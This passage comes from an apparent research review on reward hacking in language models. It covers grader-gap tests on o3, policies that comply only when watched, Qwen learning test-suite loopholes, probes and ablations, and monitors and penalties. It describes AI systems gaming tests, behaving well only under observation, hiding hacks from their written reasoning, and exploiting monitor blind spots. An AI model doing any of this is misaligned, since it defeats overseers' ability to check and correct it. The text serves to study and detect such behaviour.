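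That supports their view for the purpose-built model, but o3 might have found it more believable that a grader cares about code style than that OpenAI's leadership does. When the researchers asked two o3 checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for every authority, and the grader's documents gained no clear advantage. The researchers consider this weak evidence. They also repeated the analysis using only runs in which o3 had correctly recalled a preference. The grader's advantage over each other authority still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997, but this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs on each of ten sets of tasks.

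The models rarely seemed suspicious of the documents. In about 80,000 transcripts, automated graders and manual review found one clear case in which a model wondered whether the implanted information was a false lead. Some models guessed that they were in a test but were wrong about its purpose. The search could only find doubts that a model wrote down. In a discussion of Højmark and colleagues' work, one commenter thought fake documents might stop working on models with a more coherent picture of the world, because those models would notice false information more easily.

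The researchers also had to revise the documents and the training procedure many times before the results became reliable. If a new model showed no gap, an evaluator would have trouble telling whether it didn't seek reward or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

### Whether behaviour can show why a policy complies

Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that no behavioural evidence from training can certify that a policy complies unconditionally. Let ω be 1 for an episode if the policy's behaviour has consequences for it, such as a training update, a verdict in an evaluation or a decision about deployment, and 0 otherwise. Policy π_u obeys its designers' rules in every episode. Policy π_c obeys them only when it estimates that ω is probably 1. An example of π_c would be an email agent that keeps messages private while someone reviews its traffic, and forwards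 a few to rescue a stalled negotiation once the reviews stop. Any training objective L depends only on episodes where ω = 1, so if the two policies behave alike in those episodes,

L(π_u) = L(π_c).

Policies A and B in the bug-repair example also behaved identically in training, but a developer could separate them by making a test file writable. Here, the developer would have to score behaviour in episodes that by definition nobody scores. Disguising a test as ordinary use doesn't remove this contradiction, because the results still count and ω is still 1. Some other conditional policy could also respond to whatever still distinguishes the disguised test from real use. Baum and colleagues add that when developers repeatedly train against the failures they detect, they select for getting past detection rather than for compliance. They prefer to use controls outside the model to make the most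 serious violations impossible.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, makes a similar point without the formalism. A policy might give the same compliant answer because it represents the relevant value, because it responds to signs of an evaluation, or because it is pursuing reward, so its outputs under sampled conditions don't identify the disposition behind them. Zare proposes disturbing the system's internal state for some time, then stopping to see whether the system returns to its earlier behaviour. The test needs a control system that behaves the same way under evaluation but acquired that behaviour by a different route. If both systems recover the same way, the test hasn't distinguished them.

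These arguments are sound for tests that leave the policy's beliefs alone. Bayes' theorem gives

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | follows grader) / P(result | follows designers).

If grader-following and designer-following policies pass an ordinary test equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence either way. The two hypotheses predict different behaviour once the policy believes that the grader and the designers disagree. Suppose that 80% of grader-following policies would then have a gap above 50 points, compared with 10% of designer-following ones. Finding such a gap would multiply the odds that the policy follows the grader by 8. These percentages are invented, and researchers have tested too few models with known preferences to estimate the real ones. But the ratio can differ from 1 even if its exact value is unknown, so behaviour can be evidence of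 a policy's reasons when an experimenter changes the policy's beliefs.

The grader gap doesn't separate π_u from π_c. It changes what a policy believes is rewarded, whereas those two policies differ in what they do when they expect no consequences. A policy could follow OpenAI's leadership whenever it expected consequences and ignore the leadership the rest of the time. It would expect consequences in both copies, so it would follow the leadership in both and look well aligned. To catch it, an evaluator would need documents convincing it that nobody records certain episodes. That false belief could make π_c misbehave in an episode that someone does record, because π_c acts on its estimate of ω rather than on ω itself.

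Baum and colleagues could reply that a more perceptive policy would not be fooled by the documents, and that training on the test's results would favour such policies. The first point means that testing can't certify a policy as safe from later misbehaviour, since no finite series of tests can exclude every policy that would pass them all and misbehave later. A failed test is still evidence against a policy, however. The late o3 checkpoint's 87% and 9% are strong evidence that its promise-keeping in that task was conditional, and Baum and colleagues cite the o3 results in support of their own account. The second point is a good reason for developers to keep the results of such tests out of training.

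A large grader gap doesn't show why a policy's behaviour depends on what the grader rewards. The policy's goal might be approval itself, or avoiding retraining. *Demand characteristics* argues that some of the same o3 run's behaviour in an earlier study could arise without a misaligned goal. Psychologists use the term for cases where the subjects of an experiment guess its purpose and adjust their behaviour to match. Language models learn about reward models and evaluations before reinforcement learning begins, so they can reason about what someone is assessing. Training then strengthens this reasoning when it happens to earn reward.

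An evaluator might distinguish some of these motives by implanting one more belief, that the grader still produces scores but nobody uses them. A policy that sought approval only to avoid retraining should then stop pursuing high scores, while one that had merely learned to work out what a grader rewards would probably continue.

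## Tests for a suppressed disposition and its internal base

When developers correct a flawed reward and continue training, hacking often stops. The policy may have lost its disposition to hack or, if internal masks are possible, the new training may have blocked the disposition without removing it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, by Beigi, Jin and Huang, offers some of the most direct evidence on this. The researchers corrected a flawed reward partway through training, then restored the flaw after the hacking stopped.

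### What the model learned before it hacked

The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, was trained on programming-contest problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests that a program passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. A complete test suite supplied the true reward. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and less than 0.1 on the true reward. The model saw only the problem statements, so it had to find the loopholes itself.

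To follow what the model was learning, the researchers showed it a fixed set of problems with finished programs at each checkpoint. They asked three questions about each program:

- Does it solve the problem?
- Would a limited test suite accept it?
- Is there a specific way it could pass such tests without solving the problem?

Two other language models rated the answers from 0 to 5. After the researchers reduced each rating to high or low, human checkers agreed with 92% of the ratings they audited. The researchers call what the questions measure PRIME, after the paper's title. Scores on the first question crossed their threshold at about step 27 of training, those on the second at step 47 and those on the third at step 103. Sustained hacking, meaning a hack rate of at least 0.25 at two checks in a row, did not begin until step 164.

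The rating on the first question measured how clearly the model assessed a program, so a confident wrong answer could score well. Its early rise doesn't mean that the model could already tell good programs from bad ones. At step 40, the model's reasoning defended 82% of the known hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it defended only 14% and acknowledged that 74% were incorrect. Some of the model's first hacks may therefore have been closer to mistakes than to cheating.

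The researchers combine the three ratings into one score:

Φ = the share of known hacks for which all three answers score at least 4.

This score helped to forecast hacking. Among checkpoints with a current hack rate below 0.05, the rate twenty steps later was 0.05 for those with a low Φ and 0.37 for those with a high Φ. A developer who looked only at behaviour would have seen no difference at the first measurement.

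Φ measures how well a model explains a hack when asked about it, so an honest programmer who is good at reviewing code would also score highly. In a comparison of several models, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest Φ (0.82) but a hack rate of only 0.48, while the main model had a Φ of 0.78 and a hack rate of 0.65.

### Correcting the reward and restoring the flaw

At about step 180, the main model had a hack rate of 0.40 and a Φ of 0.74. Beigi and colleagues made several copies of it and continued training each copy with a different reward, without telling any of them about the change.

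The researchers trained one copy on the true reward. Its hack rate fell to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03, while Φ stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps of this training, they restored the original flawed tests. Sustained hacking resumed in 22 steps, compared with the 164 steps it took to emerge from the start of training.

For three other copies, they closed two of the loopholes and left one open. Sixty steps later, the copies were exploiting the remaining loophole on 49–61% of problems. The researchers describe this as PRIME adapting to the new reward, but the training process could account for most of the change. Each update strengthened whichever exploit still passed, and would have done so even if the model never noticed a change. The model's explanations of the remaining exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit increased, which is some evidence that understanding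 came first.

Another copy received random rewards, and its Φ fell within 70 steps to about 0.15, the level of an honest model. Training on the true reward may have preserved Φ because an honest programmer also benefits from judging whether a program is correct and what a test would miss.

### Masked, merely capable, or quick to relearn

The true reward might have masked the disposition. The model would then resemble the toy model's blocked base, and restoring the flawed reward would only have to weaken the inhibition, which would explain why the hacking returned quickly. The steady Φ would support this explanation only if Φ measured the pull towards hacking and not just the ability to explain a hack.

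Alternatively, the model may have kept the capability and lost the inclination. Beigi and colleagues call PRIME a capability, and say that a model could use it cooperatively, to write programs that satisfy both the tests and the task. The copy trained on the true reward would then resemble policy A in the bug-repair example, which can overwrite a test file but isn't disposed to. This reading predicts a steady Φ, and also a quick return, because the model would have to relearn only the inclination.

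Other experiments confirm that a model can have knowledge of a hack without the inclination to use it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) asked a smaller Qwen model whether three similar exploits were reward hacks. It recognised them as hacks both before and after the training that taught it to use them. In another of their experiments, after receiving ten passing programs from a teammate that had learned to hack, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9% of its own programs and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer, so its low rate is unlikely to be due to inability.

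A third possibility is that the disposition disappeared and the model relearned it quickly for some reason that Φ doesn't capture. The remaining hack rate of 0.03 could be enough to explain this. Suppose the training algorithm compares 16 attempts at each problem. The chance that at least one of them is a hack is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, so training on the flawed reward would reinforce hacks from the first step. If a new model hacked on one attempt in a thousand, the chance would be only 1.6%. The difference between 22 steps and 164 therefore reflects the time a new model needs to find the exploits, as well as anything that survived in the old one.

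The results fit all three readings and don't favour the masked disposition. With its weights fixed and a threshold of 0.10, the copy trained on the true reward isn't disposed to hack in the cases the researchers tested. But it is disposed to start hacking again if the flawed training resumes, and a developer who plans more training should worry about that whichever reading is right.

### Two experiments that would separate the readings

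The first experiment would keep the weights of the true-reward copy fixed and switch off whatever inhibition training on the true reward had added. If the copy started hacking without further training, its disposition was masked. Subtracting the whole change in its weights would only bring back the step-180 model, so the researchers would have to find a specific part of the network that inhibits hacking. They should also switch off the same part in a model that had never learned to hack, to check that this doesn't make it hack.

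The second experiment would train a control model to explain hacks until its Φ reached 0.73, without ever rewarding it for hacking. Once the control and the true-reward copy had received the same amount of training on the true reward, both would train on the flawed one. If the copy retained only the ability to explain hacks, the control should start hacking about as quickly as the copy does.

| Reading | Inhibition switched off, no further training | Return of hacking compared with the control |
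|---|---|---|
| Masked disposition | Hacks at once | Faster |
| Capability without the disposition | Doesn't hack | About the same |
| Lost disposition, quickly relearned | Doesn't hack | Faster |

An easier check would be to give the true-reward copy harder problems, or to tell it that the flawed tests are back. If it hacked immediately, that would show a disposition that the original test conditions had missed. If it stayed honest, the disposition could still be there, because whatever blocks it might also work under the new conditions.

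### Looking for the causal base

The first experiment depends on finding the relevant parts of the network. Beigi and colleagues searched for something like a causal base in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input.

At each layer of the network, the activations form a long list of numbers, h. The researchers recorded h just before the model answered each of the three questions. For each question, they averaged h over the examples where the answer went on to score 4 or 5, and subtracted the average over those where it scored 0 or 1:

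v = mean(h for high scores) − mean(h for low scores).

The result is a direction in activation space. The researchers scored each new input with a linear probe, which measures how far the input's activations lie along that direction, v·h/‖v‖. The probes ranked a high-scoring example above a low-scoring one 85–90% of the time, and 81–86% of the time on types of exploit that the researchers had left out when they calculated the directions. When they shuffled the labels, the probes did little better than chance. Each of the three signals appeared in the activations a few steps before it appeared in the model's answers.

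A probe can detect information that the network never uses. To test whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers removed them while the model was running:

h′ = h − α (v·h/‖v‖²) v.

Setting α = 1 removes the component of h along v and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v points along the first axis, h′ is (0, 4).

Removing the directions for all three questions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, and strengthening them raised it. Removing random directions, directions from shuffled labels or a direction associated with coding success had less effect on hacking. Removing the directions for the three questions lowered the model's accuracy on coding problems with no evaluator only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.59, whereas removing the coding-success direction lowered it to 0.44.

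These controls are good evidence that the directions help to cause hacking and that the drop in hacking didn't come from general damage to the model. However, removing the directions also reduced the number of partly correct programs that passed the flawed tests, and it increased ordinary failures, so many of the lost hacks evidently did not become correct solutions. The researchers conclude that the directions are involved in evaluator-dependent behaviour in general, and they don't recommend removing them to cure hacking.

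The researchers have therefore found at most part of the causal base. A policy that can no longer work out what the tests check will hack less even if it is as inclined to hack as ever. By Lewis's completeness condition, the base of a deliberate hack would have to include that inclination too. The researchers also calculated the directions while the model was judging finished programs, when it had no opportunity to hack.

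A better place to look for the inclination is in the differences between the step-180 model and the true-reward copy from the reward switch. The two have almost the same Φ, 0.74 and 0.73, but hack rates of 0.40 and 0.03. A researcher could compare their activations while both write programs for the same problems. Because the models are about equally able to explain hacks, the differences would be more likely to concern whether a model uses that ability. Some would still come from ordinary progress at programming, so the researcher would have to remove or restore each difference and see whether hacking changed.

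Even a direction that strongly changes the hack rate may have little to do with hacking in particular. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026), which worked with a model's representations of emotions, as evidence that changing a model's internal state can change its propensity to hack. An emotion such as desperation could plausibly affect many other kinds of behaviour too. Its representation might act like the temperature of a glass, which changes how likely the glass is to break but isn't its fragility. An evaluator could check this by testing whether the same change also affects behaviour unrelated to rewards.

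### Prohibitions and penalties during training

In the reward switch, hacking stopped because it was no longer rewarded. Developers can also try to discourage hacking while the loophole remains open. A prohibition in the prompt can sharply reduce hacking in a model whose weights are fixed, but during training the reward keeps strengthening the hacks and so works against the prohibition.

Hu and colleagues trained four models on difficult programming problems with a prompt that described three exploits. In some runs, they also asked for hacks in the prompt. In others, they forbade them or added that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. The prohibitions delayed hacking and modestly reduced it, but all four models still learned to hack, and almost every program that passed the flawed tests was a hack. This was a severe test of a prohibition because the prompt contained exact instructions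 for hacking and the problems were so hard that the models almost never earned the reward honestly. A prohibition might last longer on tasks where honest work often succeeds.

In the prohibited runs, both Qwen models left the exploit out of their written reasoning, or presented it as legitimate, in at least 97% of confirmed hacks. Gemma-3-12B usually acknowledged it. The smaller Qwen model still called the exploits hacks when asked about someone else's program, but when asked about its own, it sometimes described them as precautions against hacking. A researcher who asked only about the model's own conduct could have wrongly concluded that it couldn't recognize the exploits as hacks.

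Instead of relying on a prohibition, a developer can use a monitor to flag suspected hacks and deduct reward for them. Wong and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests. It earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for code that compiled, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. Suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are random. The expected rewards, if about 35% of honest attempts succeed, are

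- hack: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8;
- honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest work earns more reward, and simulated monitors of this kind suppressed hacking fairly well. Real monitors of similar or greater accuracy did worse, and most runs still ended in hacking. These monitors' mistakes follow patterns, so training can reinforce the hacks they miss.

Better-designed monitoring was much more effective in two other tasks. In one, the model answered medical questions and could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. The improved monitors cut this behaviour by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the other, the model wrote biographies and could gain reward by inventing details. The best language-model monitor lowered hacking by 86 points, but the best probe lowered it by only 9. Wong and colleagues stress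 that no method eliminated hacking without some loss of performance.

The improved rates come from tests after training, so the monitors changed the policy's own behaviour rather than just catching its hacks. The rates don't show whether training removed the disposition's causal base or only blocked it. To get some indication, researchers could continue training without the monitor and compare how quickly hacking returns with how quickly a model that has never encountered the loophole learns to hack.

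Using the same probe to detect the internal base after training against it would be unreliable. In some coding runs, a penalty based on a probe kept hacking from taking hold but also shifted the activations. On the same text, the probe's score was on average 0.32 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the trained model's activations than with the original model's. A low score after such training may mean only that the representation has moved. Discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them avoided the shift. This problem doesn't directly affect the PRIME probes, because Beigi and colleagues never used them in training.

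Penalties can also make hacking harder to see in a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's reasoning as well as its answers. According to results quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise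 its models' written reasoning.

A model's reasoning can also become misleading when training does not penalize hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication study by Britain's AI Security Institute, used a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original outputs. The models learned to hack, but their reasoning described solving the problem honestly.

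Google's figures suggest how far a count of admitted hacks could mislead a developer. Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did. For every 100 hacks at the start of the run, the model mentioned about 89. By the end there would be 126 hacks, of which it mentioned about 80. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have recorded a fall of about 10%.
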